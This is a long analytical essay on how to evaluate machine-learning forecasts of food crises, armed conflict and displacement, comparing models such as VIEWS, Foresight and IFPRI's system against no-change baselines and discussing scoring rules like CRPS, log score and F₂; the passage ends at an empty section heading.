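The World Bank published two models in 2020, both using data for 1,162 districts in 21 countries. *Predicting Food Crises* (Andree, Chamorro Elizondo and colleagues, 2020) uses a random forest to predict outbreaks of food crisis in individual districts from rainfall, crop stress, food prices and conflict. Crises are rare, so a model that never warns of one can still look accurate. The team therefore lets users set how heavily a missed crisis counts relative to a false alarm, and trains the model to minimise the weighted total of the two errors.

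The forecasts compared well with those of experts, particularly for dates further ahead. The model also leaves out past IPC phases, so it can run when no recent assessment exists. The other model, described in the World Bank's *Modeling food crises*, makes forecasts for whole countries. It starts from past phases and simulates many possible futures to estimate the probability that, for example, a third of the population will be in crisis. It has only about a decade of good data, so its designers let experts adjust it when something unprecedented happens.

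Balashankar and colleagues added news coverage as a predictor. They searched 11.2 million English-language articles for phrases that appear as causes of hunger, such as "floods", and kept the 167 that helped predict IPC phases in 2009–10. For each district and month, they calculated the share of local news that mentioned each phrase. In Yambio, a county in South Sudan, news about crop pests peaked in September 2016, five months before the county rose from Phase 2 to Phase 3. The satellite measure of damaged vegetation peaked only one month before the rise.

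The team trained its models on earlier dates and tested them on later ones. At a precision of 80 percent, a random forest without news predicted 1,145 of the 1,852 outbreaks. With news, it predicted 1,677, or 91 percent. *Reading between the lines* describes the system as 46 percent more accurate than existing systems. In the original paper, 46 percent is the increase from 1,145 to 1,677, which is the gain in recall over the team's own model without news.

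There are two reasons to expect less than 91 percent in practice. First, the team seems to have used the test results to choose the warning thresholds that give 80 percent precision, whereas a user must choose thresholds before knowing the outcomes. Second, the published rule declares an outbreak only if the forecast for the following quarter is also high. If that second forecast also looks three months ahead, it uses data from the quarter in which the outbreak begins, including that quarter's IPC phase. Nobody would have these data three months before the outbreak.

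The model also depends on news coverage, and it was more accurate in places with more of it. When the team removed the ten largest news sources, which supplied 38 percent of the articles, the model's error rose by 39 percent but stayed below that of the model without news.

A test with a stricter definition of success produced much lower numbers. *Predicting Food-Security Crises in the Horn of Africa Using Machine Learning* (Busker, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on data from Kenya, Somalia and Ethiopia from 2009 to 2019 and tested it on 2019 to 2022, when 153 crises began. The paper counted a prediction as wrong if the model predicted a crisis even one assessment too early. Up to three months ahead, the model caught about 20 percent of the 96 crises in herding areas, 20 to 50 percent of the 22 in areas that mix herding and farming, and none of the 35 in crop-farming areas.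 FEWS NET's analysts did about as well as the model in the herding and mixed areas, and caught roughly 25 to 65 percent of the crises in crop-farming areas.

Busker and colleagues report a low false alarm rate, around 5 percent of all the cases in which no crisis began. If analysts assessed each of the 82 herding districts ten times, there were about 720 such cases, which implies 36 false alarms. The model caught about 19 onsets in these districts, so only about 35 percent of its alarms would have been correct.

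The model beat the no-change forecast at predicting the general level of hunger, but it consistently underestimated Phase 4. It also missed the crisis that followed the start of the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, in November 2020. The conflict data clearly showed the fighting three months before the hunger appeared in FEWS NET's assessments, but the training data included no war as large, so the model had no example of how a war on that scale affects food. An engineer at FEWS NET (2026) raises the same problem about the invasion of Ukraine, which cut off wheat and fertiliser exports.

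### Do the models beat no change?

*Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader test, with data from 80 countries between 2007 and 2024. The models were used to predict three things up to nine months ahead: whether an area would be in Phase 3 or worse, whether it would be in Phase 4 or worse, and whether it would deteriorate into or within a crisis. Only the first worked well enough to pursue. For the other two, fewer than 5 percent of cases were positive in half of the test periods, which left the models too little to learn from. A donor can therefore use the models to predict where there will be a crisis, but they are poor at finding the emergencies and deteriorations that a forecast of no change would miss.

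For Phase 3 or worse, the researchers made a fair effort to test the models against a forecast of no change. They looked separately at areas whose status had changed at some point, because a forecast of no change is almost impossible to beat where the status never changes. In those areas, the models had better Brier scores than the forecast of no change. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a crisis and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. The best model scored 0.16 against IPC assessments and 0.14 against FEWS NET's.

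The comparison still favours the models, as Machefer and colleagues acknowledge, because the no-change forecast can only be 0 or 100 percent. If it is right 75 percent of the time, its Brier score is 0.25. Replacing those probabilities with 25 and 75 percent would improve the score to 0.19 without any new information about hunger. This hedged version would be a better baseline. Even against the unhedged version, one of the two leading models had no statistically significant advantage when the researchers included all areas and used FEWS NET's assessments as the outcome.

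Comparing scores across datasets can also mislead. For Afghanistan, the model scored 0.96 against IPC assessments and 0.40 against FEWS NET's on a measure that summarises precision across all levels of recall. But 91 percent of the IPC cases were crises, compared with 29 percent in the FEWS NET data, which start earlier, so random guessing would have scored 0.91 and 0.29 respectively. The model therefore beat guessing by 0.05 on the IPC data and by 0.11 on the FEWS NET data, even though its FEWS NET score was much lower.

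The inputs may explain why the models are better at identifying hungry places than at predicting when a crisis will occur. The forecasts relied heavily on the general level of food prices and an index of national risk, both of which change slowly, and little on outbreaks of fighting. Yet in a separate analysis of causes, Machefer and colleagues estimate that a surge in conflict raises the chance of a crisis three months later by 1.7 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on the conflict dataset.

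Removing the last known phase from the inputs lowered the scores by at most seven points in models that can handle missing data. The forecasts could therefore continue for a while without new assessments, which is useful in periods like early 2025, when FEWS NET was offline.

### What "94.1 percent" means

The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) has a model with a more impressive score. In April 2025 IFPRI reported that the model identified 94.1 percent of the cases that the IPC classified as Phase 3 or worse (its recall). CGIAR's *As famine data dries up, can AI step in?* also reports that 77.5 percent of the severe cases the model predicted came true within three to 12 months (its precision). The test probably used dates outside the model's training data, since the Food Security Portal's *Predicting Food Crisis* describes an initial version that was trained on data from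 2017–2021 and tested on outcomes from 2022.

None of these accounts gives the score of a no-change forecast, which could be nearly as high. Suppose 500 areas are in crisis, and 450 of them were already in crisis at the last assessment. A forecast that copied the last map would have a recall of 90 percent but miss all 50 new crises. To judge the model, a donor needs to know how many new crises it caught.

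IFPRI's team has since tested a version for 52 countries on 2025, after training it on the three years before. Three months ahead, recall was 87.4 percent and precision about 70 percent. The team emphasises a stable F₂ score of 0.83 to 0.84. This score combines precision (P) and recall (R) but gives recall more weight:

F₂ = 5PR / (4P + R)

A rule that always warned of a crisis would have a recall of 100 percent. In a typical test period of Machefer and colleagues' IPC data, about half of the cases were crises. At that rate, the rule's precision would be about 50 percent and its F₂ score about 0.83. The proportion in IFPRI's test may differ, and IFPRI's model probably raises fewer false alarms than this rule, but the F₂ score alone is poor evidence of skill.

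One of the published figures must also be wrong, or must describe different cases from the others. For estimates of the current month, the Food Security Portal lists a recall of 92.9 percent, a precision of 61 percent and an accuracy of 55 percent. For every 100 areas in crisis, the first two figures imply seven misses and 59 false alarms. At 55 percent accuracy, those 66 errors would be 45 percent of all cases, so there would be about 147 cases. Only 47 of them would be cases without a crisis, which is too few to produce 59 false alarms.

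The table separates the scores for predicting new crises from those that also count crises already under way.

| Forecast | Event | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | New crisis | 0% | – |
| FEWS NET's analysts, scored by Balashankar and colleagues | New crisis | 51% | 71% |
| Balashankar and colleagues' model with news | New crisis | 91% | 80% |
| Busker and colleagues' model, herding areas | New crisis | about 20% | roughly 35%, by the estimate above |
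| IFPRI's first version | Any crisis | 94.1% | 77.5% |
| IFPRI's 2025 test, three months ahead | Any crisis | 87.4% | about 70% |

The news articles alone can't explain the gap between 91 and 20 percent, because Balashankar and colleagues' model caught 62 percent of outbreaks even without them. The studies also differ in the countries they cover, how they define a new crisis and how they treat early warnings. A donor choosing between such models should have both tested on the same districts and dates, and compared with FEWS NET's projections and a no-change forecast that copies the latest map forward.

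### Modelling famine itself

None of the scores above is for famine alone, and the models may lack an input that is very important for predicting it. Tufts University's *Predicting the Conditions That Create Famine* (2026) presents studies by more than 30 researchers, published in August. Paul Howe, who co-edited them, argues that drought, war or an economic shock puts pressure on already vulnerable people, but that famine also needs a "hold", something that prevents relief. In one of the models, the pressure in southern Sudan in 1998 came largely from drought and a counterinsurgency campaign. A ban on humanitarian flights was one of the holds.

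Other studies in the set trace how climate shocks in Yemen led to food insecurity and then malnutrition, and how environmental and political pressures combined in the Somali famine of 2011–12. These models explain how famines develop, but Tufts gives no accuracy scores for them. They suggest an experiment, because two districts can have the same failed harvest and food prices, and only the one that aid can't reach may go on to famine. Machefer and colleagues' inputs include rainfall, prices, conflict and displacement, but not whether aid can get in. Researchers could add a measure of access, such as a record of closed roads and refused flights, and see whether the model then predicts more of the moves into Phase 4 that a no-change forecast always misses.

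## Test a conflict forecast on new wars as well as old ones

War, like hunger, tends to persist in the same places. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that countries have no recorded conflict deaths in 87 percent of months, and the 55 km squares VIEWS uses have none in 99 percent. A model can therefore score well on average without being able to forecast the start of a war.

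### Why past violence predicts future violence

The best predictor of conflict is past conflict, says Katayoun Kishi, ACLED's chief data scientist, in The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026). One reason is that wars often restart. Mittermaier and colleagues add that past violence probably stands in for unmeasured causes, which have already been strong enough to lead to deaths.

Another, more practical reason is that records of violence are often the only data that are both local and monthly. Figures on income or government usually cover a whole country for a whole year, and they change slowly.

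In a place at peace, the record shows no recent violence, so a model has to rely on figures that change slowly. These can show that a country is fragile, but not that a war will begin in a particular month. Mittermaier and colleagues conclude that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will erupt.

The war in Tigray shows what this can miss. *The promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting* (Murphy, Sharpe and Huang, 2024) recounts how Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, made peace with Eritrea and won the Nobel Peace Prize. In November 2020 he sent troops into Tigray, which few governments had expected. Earlier that year VIEWS had issued forecasts for January 2020 to December 2022. The summary in *ViEWS 2020* (Hegre, Bell and colleagues, 2021) picks out Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo for near-constant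 conflict, and Cameroon and Mozambique for signs of falling risk, but doesn't mention Ethiopia. VIEWS may still have rated Ethiopia as risky, since a short summary leaves out many countries, but a reader of the summary would have had no warning of Africa's worst war of those three years.

The same paper checked the forecasts that VIEWS published from July 2018 to December 2019 and found that they performed well compared with tests on data from 2015–17. That is reassuring, because many models do worse in real use than in tests on old data. But the check covered all places together, and most of them were either already at war or staying at peace.

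Relying on the past also makes a forecast less precise about where the deaths in a war will occur. *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) compares VIEWS's forecast for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023 with what happened. VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only seven squares passed that level. The forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's map, with high numbers in the worst squares and moderate ones all around them.

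### Two forecasting competitions

The VIEWS team has run two public competitions, which are the best evidence on how conflict models compare. In the first, researchers predicted changes in the number of deaths, both by country and by grid square in Africa. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* explains that the task focused on changes because a decade of progress had made models much better at predicting that a conflict (or peace) would continue, but they still often failed to predict changes.

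Most of the entries did worse than a forecast of no change on common measures, as Hegre and colleagues acknowledge. In a country that stays at peace, a forecast of no change has no error, while a model that predicts even a slight rise has a small one. A model can make up for many small errors by predicting a few big changes, but the models missed outbreaks in peaceful places.

In the second competition, the 2023/24 challenge, thirteen teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts of the number of deaths in state-based conflict in each month from July 2024 to June 2025. They could use data only up to April 2024, and submissions closed on 23 June, according to PRIO, so nobody could fit a model to the outcomes. The teams also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data from before that year, because a single year contains too few wars to distinguish skill from luck.

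Each forecast was a probability distribution, given as up to 1,000 possible death tolls. If 50 out of 1,000 tolls were above 100, the forecast gave a 5 percent chance of more than 100 deaths.

### How to score a distribution

Hegre and colleagues illustrate the need for distributions with two forecasts. In a slightly corrected version, they are:

- **Forecast A:** a 99 percent chance of no deaths and a 1 percent chance of 120.
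- **Forecast B:** a 40 percent chance of no deaths and a 60 percent chance of two.

Forecasts A and B both have an average of 1.2 deaths. (Hegre and colleagues print "one" instead of "two" in forecast B, which would make its average 0.6.) A user who receives only the averages can't tell that A describes a quiet place with a small risk of disaster and B describes a place where a couple of people will probably be killed.

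The challenge ranked its entries mainly by the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here y is the number of people who died, F(x) is the probability that the forecast gave to x deaths or fewer, and 1[x ≥ y] equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS is the size of the error, so a forecast of 100 deaths scores 20 if 120 people die.

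For forecast A, F(x) is 0.99 everywhere between 0 and 120. If nobody dies, the correct value is 1, so the score is 0.01² × 120 = 0.012. If 120 people die, the correct value is 0, so the score is 0.99² × 120 = 117.6. The table gives the scores for both forecasts.

| Deaths that occur | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.32 |
| 120 | 117.6 | 118.3 |

The last row should worry anyone who wants warning of new wars, because the two scores differ by less than 1 percent even though forecast A warned of 120 deaths and forecast B ruled them out.

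Averaging over many cases doesn't help much. If forecast A is exactly right for 100 districts, 120 people die in one of them and nobody dies in the other 99. Forecast A's average score is then 1.188, while a forecast that predicts no deaths in every district scores 1.2. Knowing the true risk improves the score by only 1 percent.

The challenge's second measure is more sensitive to this. It is a version of the log score, which depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened:

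log score = −log₂(probability given to the outcome)

The log score would give an infinite penalty if an outcome the forecast had ruled out occurred, so the organisers sorted death tolls into 11 ranges and added a small amount to the probability of each. In the same 100 districts, forecast A has an average log score of 0.094 and the forecaster who predicts peace with certainty has 0.114, so the gap is now 18 percent. A user who mainly wants to know about new wars should ask for the log score as well as the CRPS.

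### Simple rivals and how the entries did against them

The organisers scored several simple competing forecasts for 2018 to 2023. The table shows their average CRPS at the country level, with 2023 shown separately.

| Rival forecast | 2018–2022 | 2023 | All six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| Same deaths as in the last known month | 54.0 | 679.0 | 158.2 |
| Any of the last 12 months, equally likely | 49.2 | 50.4 | 49.4 |
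| Random months from any country in the past 20 years | 56.9 | 52.7 | 56.2 |

The second and third rivals are both forecasts of no change, but the second is far worse because of a single year. Its score of 679 across some 190 countries means an error of about 130,000 deaths in every month of 2023. Ethiopia is almost certainly the cause. The data ended in October 2022, at the height of the Tigray war, and a truce followed in November. The second rival repeated October's deaths throughout 2023, whereas the third treated them as one of 12 possibilities.

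The claim that "our model beats a no-change forecast" can mean very different things, depending on the baseline and the test period. A developer who wanted an easy win could compare the model with a forecast based on only the last month and include 2023 in the test. The fairer baseline, which the VIEWS team calls Conflictology, uses the last 12 months.

PRIO reported that, as of February 2025, Conflictology ranked ahead of every team for the true future at both the country and grid-square levels. At the country level, the closest entries were a model by Randahl and Vegelius, in which countries move between states of conflict with certain probabilities, and a regression model by Brandt. The VIEWS team's later evaluation ranked Mittermaier and colleagues first among the teams that forecast grid squares. That ranking compares only the teams, so it does not show whether the winner overtook Conflictology.

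On the earlier years, the model by Mittermaier and colleagues did beat the simple rivals, with few exceptions. Its average CRPS over the six years was 0.436, compared with 0.449 for a forecast of no deaths anywhere, an improvement of about 3 percent. As the 100 districts showed, a small improvement in this score can reflect a large improvement in knowledge, so the team ran a simulation to find out what theirs was worth. They started with nearly perfect forecasts and swapped some of those for violent squares with forecasts of peace. Each tenth that they misplaced worsened the score by 0.018 to 0.027. The model's average lead over its best rival was 0.007, which would correspond to finding three or four more of every 100 violent squares. (With less perfect forecasts, the same lead would be worth more.)

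The gain came from countries with some violence, where the model had the best average rank of the six forecasts compared. Across all countries, it ranked fifth. The model always allows for a small chance of violence, so it was bound to do worse than a forecast of no deaths in the 32 of 80 countries that had no violence in any of the six years. A ranking that counts every country equally therefore penalizes a model for assigning some probability to war.

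Conflictology, by contrast, gives a country with no deaths in the last 12 months a zero percent chance of any deaths next month. It led the competition in February 2025 even though it could not have predicted a new war in a country that had been quiet for a year. It did well because the CRPS depends heavily on the wars already killing the most people.

### How many warnings come true

Some users only need to know which places to worry about and don't want a distribution. For them, the main obstacle is that violence is rare at a local level. Mittermaier and colleagues worked with 13,110 squares covering Africa and the Middle East, and in an average month of their training data, fewer than 0.4 percent had any deaths.

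Take a model that would sound excellent in a sales presentation. It warns of 90 percent of the squares where violence will occur and gives false alarms in only 5 percent of the peaceful ones. In one month:

- 0.4 percent of 13,110 squares, or about 52, are violent, and the model warns of 47 of them.
- The other 13,058 squares are peaceful, and the model wrongly warns of 5 percent of them, or 653.
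- The model issues 700 warnings, of which 47 are right.

About 7 percent of the forecast's warnings are right. To raise that to half, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 percent to under 0.4 percent without missing more of the violence.

The same model would have much higher precision on data where violence is more common, even without forecasting any better. From 2018 to 2023, violence occurred in about 1 percent of squares each month, and precision would have been about 15 percent. For whole countries, where 13 percent of months have some deaths, precision would be 73 percent.

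New outbreaks are rarer still. If five of the 52 violent squares had previously been at peace, the model would flag four or five of them. Nearly all of the 653 false alarms would remain, since they concern peaceful squares, so fewer than one in 100 warnings about previously peaceful squares would be right.

These calculations are a little too harsh because they treat all false alarms alike. Mittermaier and colleagues found that their model's false alarms typically came in clusters of squares near active conflicts, where violence then struck some squares and spared others. An aid agency with a warehouse in the region may not mind if the fighting is 55 km from where the model predicted it. The misses were more serious. For one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, the model put the chance of violence below 1 percent before a significant number of people died there.

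### Seven of the ten deadliest countries

PRIO calls VIEWS's record strong because the system correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. PRIO does not compare these results with the simplest alternative, which is to repeat the previous year's list.

Repeating last year's list of ten countries misses only the newcomers, so if two of this year's ten are new, it gets eight right. VIEWS got seven right for 2024 and six for 2023, which beats repetition only if at least four of the ten were new in 2024 and at least five in 2023. Sudan and Gaza are obvious candidates for 2023, since wars began there that April and October, but five newcomers would be a lot for a list made up largely of long wars. For example, Nigeria and Somalia, where VIEWS expected near-constant conflict in 2020, are both among its ten for 2026.

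So the seven out of ten is weak evidence that VIEWS adds anything to last year's list, and VIEWS may even have done worse. Anyone with UCDP's data for 2023 and 2024 could find out which did better. Knowing how many of the newcomers VIEWS had named would be even more useful.

CAST's published successes need the same caution. The Economist reports that CAST correctly predicted two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in the Brazilian state of Ceará in July 2023. Criminal groups had already been fighting there, so CAST was forecasting the continuation of a conflict. An exact match also involves luck. If battles and attacks happen independently, at average rates of two and four a month, even a forecaster who knows those rates will get both numbers exactly right about 5 percent of the time. CAST makes forecasts for so many provinces that a few perfect matches are to be expected,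 and they are little evidence of how accurate its other forecasts are.

### The list for 2026

In December 2025, PRIO published VIEWS's forecast of the ten deadliest countries in 2026: Ukraine, Palestine/Israel (which VIEWS treats as one), Sudan, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ethiopia, Somalia, Syria, Yemen and Burkina Faso. PRIO also gave the number of deaths already recorded in 2025 for the first three.

| | Recorded in 2025, up to about October | Forecast for 2026 |
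|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 59,600 | 28,300 |
| Palestine/Israel | 14,000 | 7,700 |
| Sudan | 7,200 | 4,300 |

The full-year forecasts are only 47 to 60 percent of the deaths in roughly the first ten months of the previous year. For Gaza, PRIO points to the ceasefire of October 2025. It also says the model allows for the wars in Ukraine and Gaza ending in 2026. If the war in Ukraine were equally likely to continue at 57,000 deaths a year or to stop at once, the average would be 28,500, close to VIEWS's forecast of 28,300. An agency that planned for 28,300 deaths would be badly prepared for either outcome.

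Nobody can grade the full list until the year is over, but Iran is conspicuously missing from it. By mid-May 2026, The Economist was describing an uneasy truce in a conflict between Iran and the United States. The omission is an error only if Iran finishes the year among the ten deadliest countries. By VIEWS's figures, that would take more than about 1,200 deaths, the number it forecast for Burkina Faso in tenth place.

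Even then, the list alone wouldn't show how bad the error was. If VIEWS had given Iran and 49 similar countries each a 2 percent chance of a major war, we should expect one such war among them. If it had given all 50 practically no chance, the war would be evidence against the model. An evaluator could look up the probabilities that VIEWS published for Iran and for every other country that was not at war in December 2025.

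### Newer models

Two recent models reportedly outperform VIEWS. *The geometry of conflict* presents ShapeFinder, which searches the historical record for conflicts that spread in a similar pattern and uses what happened next as its forecast. On the Kenya–Somalia border, it forecast that eight grid squares would each have more than seven deaths. VIEWS forecast 19 such squares, and the true number was seven. Schincariol reports that ShapeFinder also outperformed VIEWS more generally across grid squares. But ShapeFinder uses only data on past deaths, and it starts by looking for zones where people died in the previous 12 months. It may well be better at forecasting how a war will spread, but it has little data to work with where there hasn't been one.

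The other model, DynAttn, is a neural network. In *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested it on August 2024 to July 2025. For forecasts one month ahead, its typical error was 105 deaths per country, compared with 282 for VIEWS. For forecasts twelve months ahead, it was 278, compared with 505 for VIEWS.

The comparison is unfair to VIEWS in one respect, because Iacus and colleagues counted deaths in all organised violence, while VIEWS forecasts only state-based deaths. Mexico, with 10,029 deaths in the test year, was among the six deadliest countries on the broader count. VIEWS was therefore penalised for many deaths outside the category it forecasts. The five competing models in the test also don't include a no-change forecast, and one of them, PatchTST, produced infinite errors at several lead times, so outperforming it is not evidence of accuracy.

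The measure of error raises a bigger problem for anyone interested in new wars. The test uses root mean squared error, which squares each country's error, averages the squares and takes the square root. Squaring gives the largest errors far more weight than the rest. VIEWS's error of 282 across 191 countries could come entirely from misjudging one country by 3,900 deaths in a month, and Ukraine alone had almost 4,800 deaths a month in this period. If VIEWS had also completely missed a new war that killed 100 people a month, its error would have risen by only about 0.1. DynAttn may be an advance in forecasting the course of the largest wars, but this test could hardly have detected an advance in forecasting new ones.

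Ten teams are being compared in a further challenge, run by Canada's defence department and armed forces, in which they forecast deaths and must supply machine-generated explanations of their results. Iacus and colleagues used data prepared for this challenge. PRIO, whose VIEWS team provided the data, expects the challenge to end in 2026.

### Can any model forecast a new war?

In 1994 the US government set up what became the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics working under the CIA, to advise it on which states were vulnerable to failure. Murphy and colleagues credit the group's reports with drawing attention to the field and prompting others to propose more accurate statistical methods. National data that changes slowly can reasonably support a list of vulnerable states. Such a list helps a government decide which countries to watch, but not when to act.

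Sceptics doubt that much more is possible. Thomas Chadefaux has questioned whether conflict is systematic enough to predict, given its complexity and the unpredictability of the people involved. He also looked at government bonds, whose prices should fall if investors expect a war. Murphy and colleagues report his finding that investors widely underestimated the risk of conflict and showed signs of surprise when it came. Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their failure is good evidence that new wars are hard to foresee with the information available. A model might still find a pattern that investors had overlooked.

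Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann, like Mittermaier and colleagues, warn that data on the causes of war are of very uneven quality, and that lessons from past wars may stop being valid as political conditions change. Better data could solve the first problem but not the second. Mittermaier and colleagues add that some of what looks like chance in conflict may just be missing information, for example about what the leaders of armed groups intend to do. If so, a government with good intelligence might forecast some wars that can't be forecast from public data.

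Small events can also start large wars. Syria's civil war followed protests over the torture of teenagers who had painted graffiti on school walls. No model will predict the graffiti, but a forecast can still be useful if it puts a country's chance of civil war within a year at, say, 10 percent, whatever the trigger. Sceptics and optimists disagree about whether models can distinguish a year when a country's risk is 10 percent from a year when the same country's risk is 1 percent.

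Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, who built Conflict Forecast, are the leading optimists about forecasting new wars. They argue that news helps most in peaceful places. If they are right, news could help show when a war might start, which national statistics do not. Their team entered the 2023/24 challenge, and its model was not among the top three for country-level forecasts in February 2025. This is only weak evidence against their argument, because the ranking depended mostly on places at war.

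For now, users' experience supports the sceptics. Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, told The Economist that his team finds only three public models useful, including VIEWS and CAST, and only once fighting has begun. He considers all models unreliable at predicting the onset of a new conflict. He thinks the data often miss the true triggers, because growing inequality may matter less than a change in how people perceive it. This is one office's judgement, but it agrees with the results of the competitions.

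A buyer can test this by asking for separate scores for places that were quiet when the forecast was made. It also helps to split these places by how long they have been at peace, because a country one year out of a long civil war is much easier to flag than one that has been at peace for 20 years. Conflictology assigns zero probability to violence in all of these places. A model with any ability to forecast new wars should therefore clearly beat it on the log score, and if a developer can't show this, its model forecasts only old wars.

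## Test a displacement forecast on the yearly change

Most of the people who will count as displaced next December are already displaced today. A forecast can therefore come within a few percent of the right total and still give an aid agency no new information, just as a conflict forecast can score well by predicting that last year's wars will continue. The agency needs to know how much the total will change and how many people will flee in the meantime.

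### Totals and new movement

The total is the number of people living in displacement on a given day, whether they fled last week or 20 years ago. It changes slowly because exile tends to be long. In eastern and southern Africa, the median stay is almost 16 years for people who have registered as refugees or asylum-seekers since 2001, according to *Global Trends* (2026), the annual count by the UN refugee agency (UNHCR).

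New movement is the number of times people flee during a period, and it can rise while the total number of displaced people falls. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre (IDMC) tracks people who flee within their own countries. Its *Global Report on Internal Displacement 2026* (2026) records 32.3 million movements caused by conflict in 2025, 60 percent more than in 2024 and the most ever. Yet the number of people living in internal displacement because of conflict fell by 7 percent, to 68.6 million.

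This happened partly because many people went home, and partly because someone who flees three times counts as three movements. About 10 million of the movements were in Iran, but Iran was not among the five countries with the most internally displaced people at the end of the year. The fifth had 4.4 million, so most of Iran's movements must have been short or repeated. A family that leaves Tehran for two weeks needs shelter during that time but doesn't appear in December's total.

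The two measures are connected:

change in total = people who flee and stay away − people who return or settle + births − deaths ± corrections to the records

Foresight, the Danish Refugee Council's model, forecasts the total number of displaced people. Readers can easily mistake a forecast rise in that total for the number of people who will flee. For example, Arab News' *Global displacement ‘to rise by 6.7m people by end of 2026’* describes the council's 2025 forecast as 6.7 million people "newly displaced". The total would rise by 6.7 million if seven million people fled and almost nobody went home, but also if 30 million fled and most soon returned. An agency would have to prepare very differently for each case.

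### How a small error can exceed the whole change

Suppose a country has 2 million displaced people. A model forecasts 2.1 million for next year, and the true figure turns out to be 2.3 million. The model forecast a rise of 100,000 and the actual rise was 300,000, so it missed two-thirds of the change. Measured against the total, the same error of 200,000 is only about 9 percent.

A no-change forecast would have been wrong by the year's change, 300,000. The model's skill score is therefore 1 − 200,000/300,000, or 33 percent. Dividing both errors by the total doesn't change the score, so readers can still calculate it when a developer publishes only percentage errors, as long as the no-change forecast's error is published too.

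The yearly change in the number of displaced people worldwide is usually small compared with the total. In 2025 the total fell by 5.4 million, or about 4 percent, to 117.8 million. A forecast of the total that was off by 5 percent would have been wrong by 5.9 million, more than the year's change.

### How Foresight did in tests

The Danish Refugee Council and IBM built Foresight and published its first detailed scores for a UN review. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Card* (2020) gives average errors for two countries. The team trained the model on data up to a given year, forecast the following years and compared its forecasts with the known totals. The last column adds the skill scores that these errors imply. A negative score means the model did worse than a forecast of no change.

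| Forecast | Foresight's error | No-change error | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, 1 year ahead | 6.9% | 7.0% | 1% |
| Afghanistan, 2 years ahead | 5.7% | 4.9% | −16% |
| Afghanistan, 3 years ahead | 7.6% | 8.0% | 5% |
| Myanmar, 1 year ahead | 8.1% | 15.1% | 46% |
| Myanmar, 2 years ahead | 15.8% | 19.0% | 17% |
| Myanmar, 3 years ahead | 20.0% | 22.2% | 10% |

Foresight barely improved on the no-change forecast for Afghanistan, but for Myanmar it removed nearly half of that forecast's error one year ahead. The advantage for Myanmar shrank quickly at longer lead times. According to the model card, Foresight works better in Afghanistan, where war affected much of the country, than in Myanmar, where displacement was more local and national statistics may not reflect it. Foresight's errors are smaller for Afghanistan, but so are those of the no-change forecast.

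These tests cover only a few years per country. In a longer test, from 2010 to 2019, Foresight's one-year error was 8 percent for Afghanistan and 10 percent for Myanmar, against 11.2 and 15.4 percent for a forecast of no change. Those errors give respectable skill scores of 29 and 35 percent.

But the longer period includes 2017, when close to a million Rohingya fled Myanmar, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge that Foresight would have missed this. An average can hide such a failure. A model that is wrong by 5 percent in nine years and by 55 percent in the tenth has an average error of 10 percent. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data, the UN review also concluded that Foresight could not capture sudden displacement because of limits in its data.

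Human forecasters did poorly in 2017 too. Three weeks before the Rohingya began to arrive in Bangladesh, UNHCR's monitoring tool rated the risk of an emergency there as medium (Kjærum and Madsen, 2025, *Pushing the boundaries of anticipatory action using machine learning*). UNHCR had a small team there for 34,000 long-term refugees, and little emergency stock.

Kjærum and Madsen, who work for the council, also report a much larger test of 214 forecasts for 26 countries. The average error was 19 percent and the median 11 percent, so a minority of very large errors must have raised the average. About 60 percent of the forecasts were too low. The test includes about eight forecasts per country, but Foresight has been in use only since 2020, so most must be reconstructions of what it would have forecast in earlier years.

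The test mainly compares Foresight with the aid plans that agencies draw up together each year. In the 123 cases with both a plan and a Foresight forecast, the plans had an average error of 23 percent (median 17) and Foresight had an average error of 19 percent (median 12). In an earlier comparison by Nair and colleagues, Foresight beat the plans in nine of 13 countries. An agency that takes its planning figures from these plans therefore has reason to switch. But Kjærum and Madsen give no score across the 26 countries for a no-change forecast, which repeats last year's total. If that forecast would also have beaten the plans, an agency could have had much of the benefit without using a model.

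They do make this comparison for AHEAD, the council's model for forecasting displacement within a country a few months ahead. In 315 test forecasts for the provinces of Burkina Faso, AHEAD's average error was 15 percent and the no-change forecast's was 21 percent, a skill score of 29 percent. Continuing each province's trend from the previous two years also gave an error of 21 percent. AHEAD's true advantage may be larger, because some provinces' figures stay constant for suspiciously long periods. Someone may have re-entered the old figure without a new count, which would make the no-change forecast look more accurate than it was.

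AHEAD was least accurate when displacement rose sharply. In the quarter of cases with the largest relative increases, where displacement grew by more than about 35 percent, its average error was 34 percent. Kjærum and Madsen found that Foresight had an even greater weakness in such cases, and they compare it to the difficulty conflict models have in predicting the onset of war.

They also calculate that an agency that acted whenever AHEAD forecast a rise of at least 10,000 people would act in 12 percent of cases and make the right decision in 90 percent. If half of the wrong decisions were false alarms and half were misses, then in every 100 cases the agency would act correctly in seven, act needlessly in five and miss five large rises. Large rises would therefore occur in 12 of the 100 cases, so an agency that never acted would be right 88 percent of the time.

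### Published forecasts against what happened

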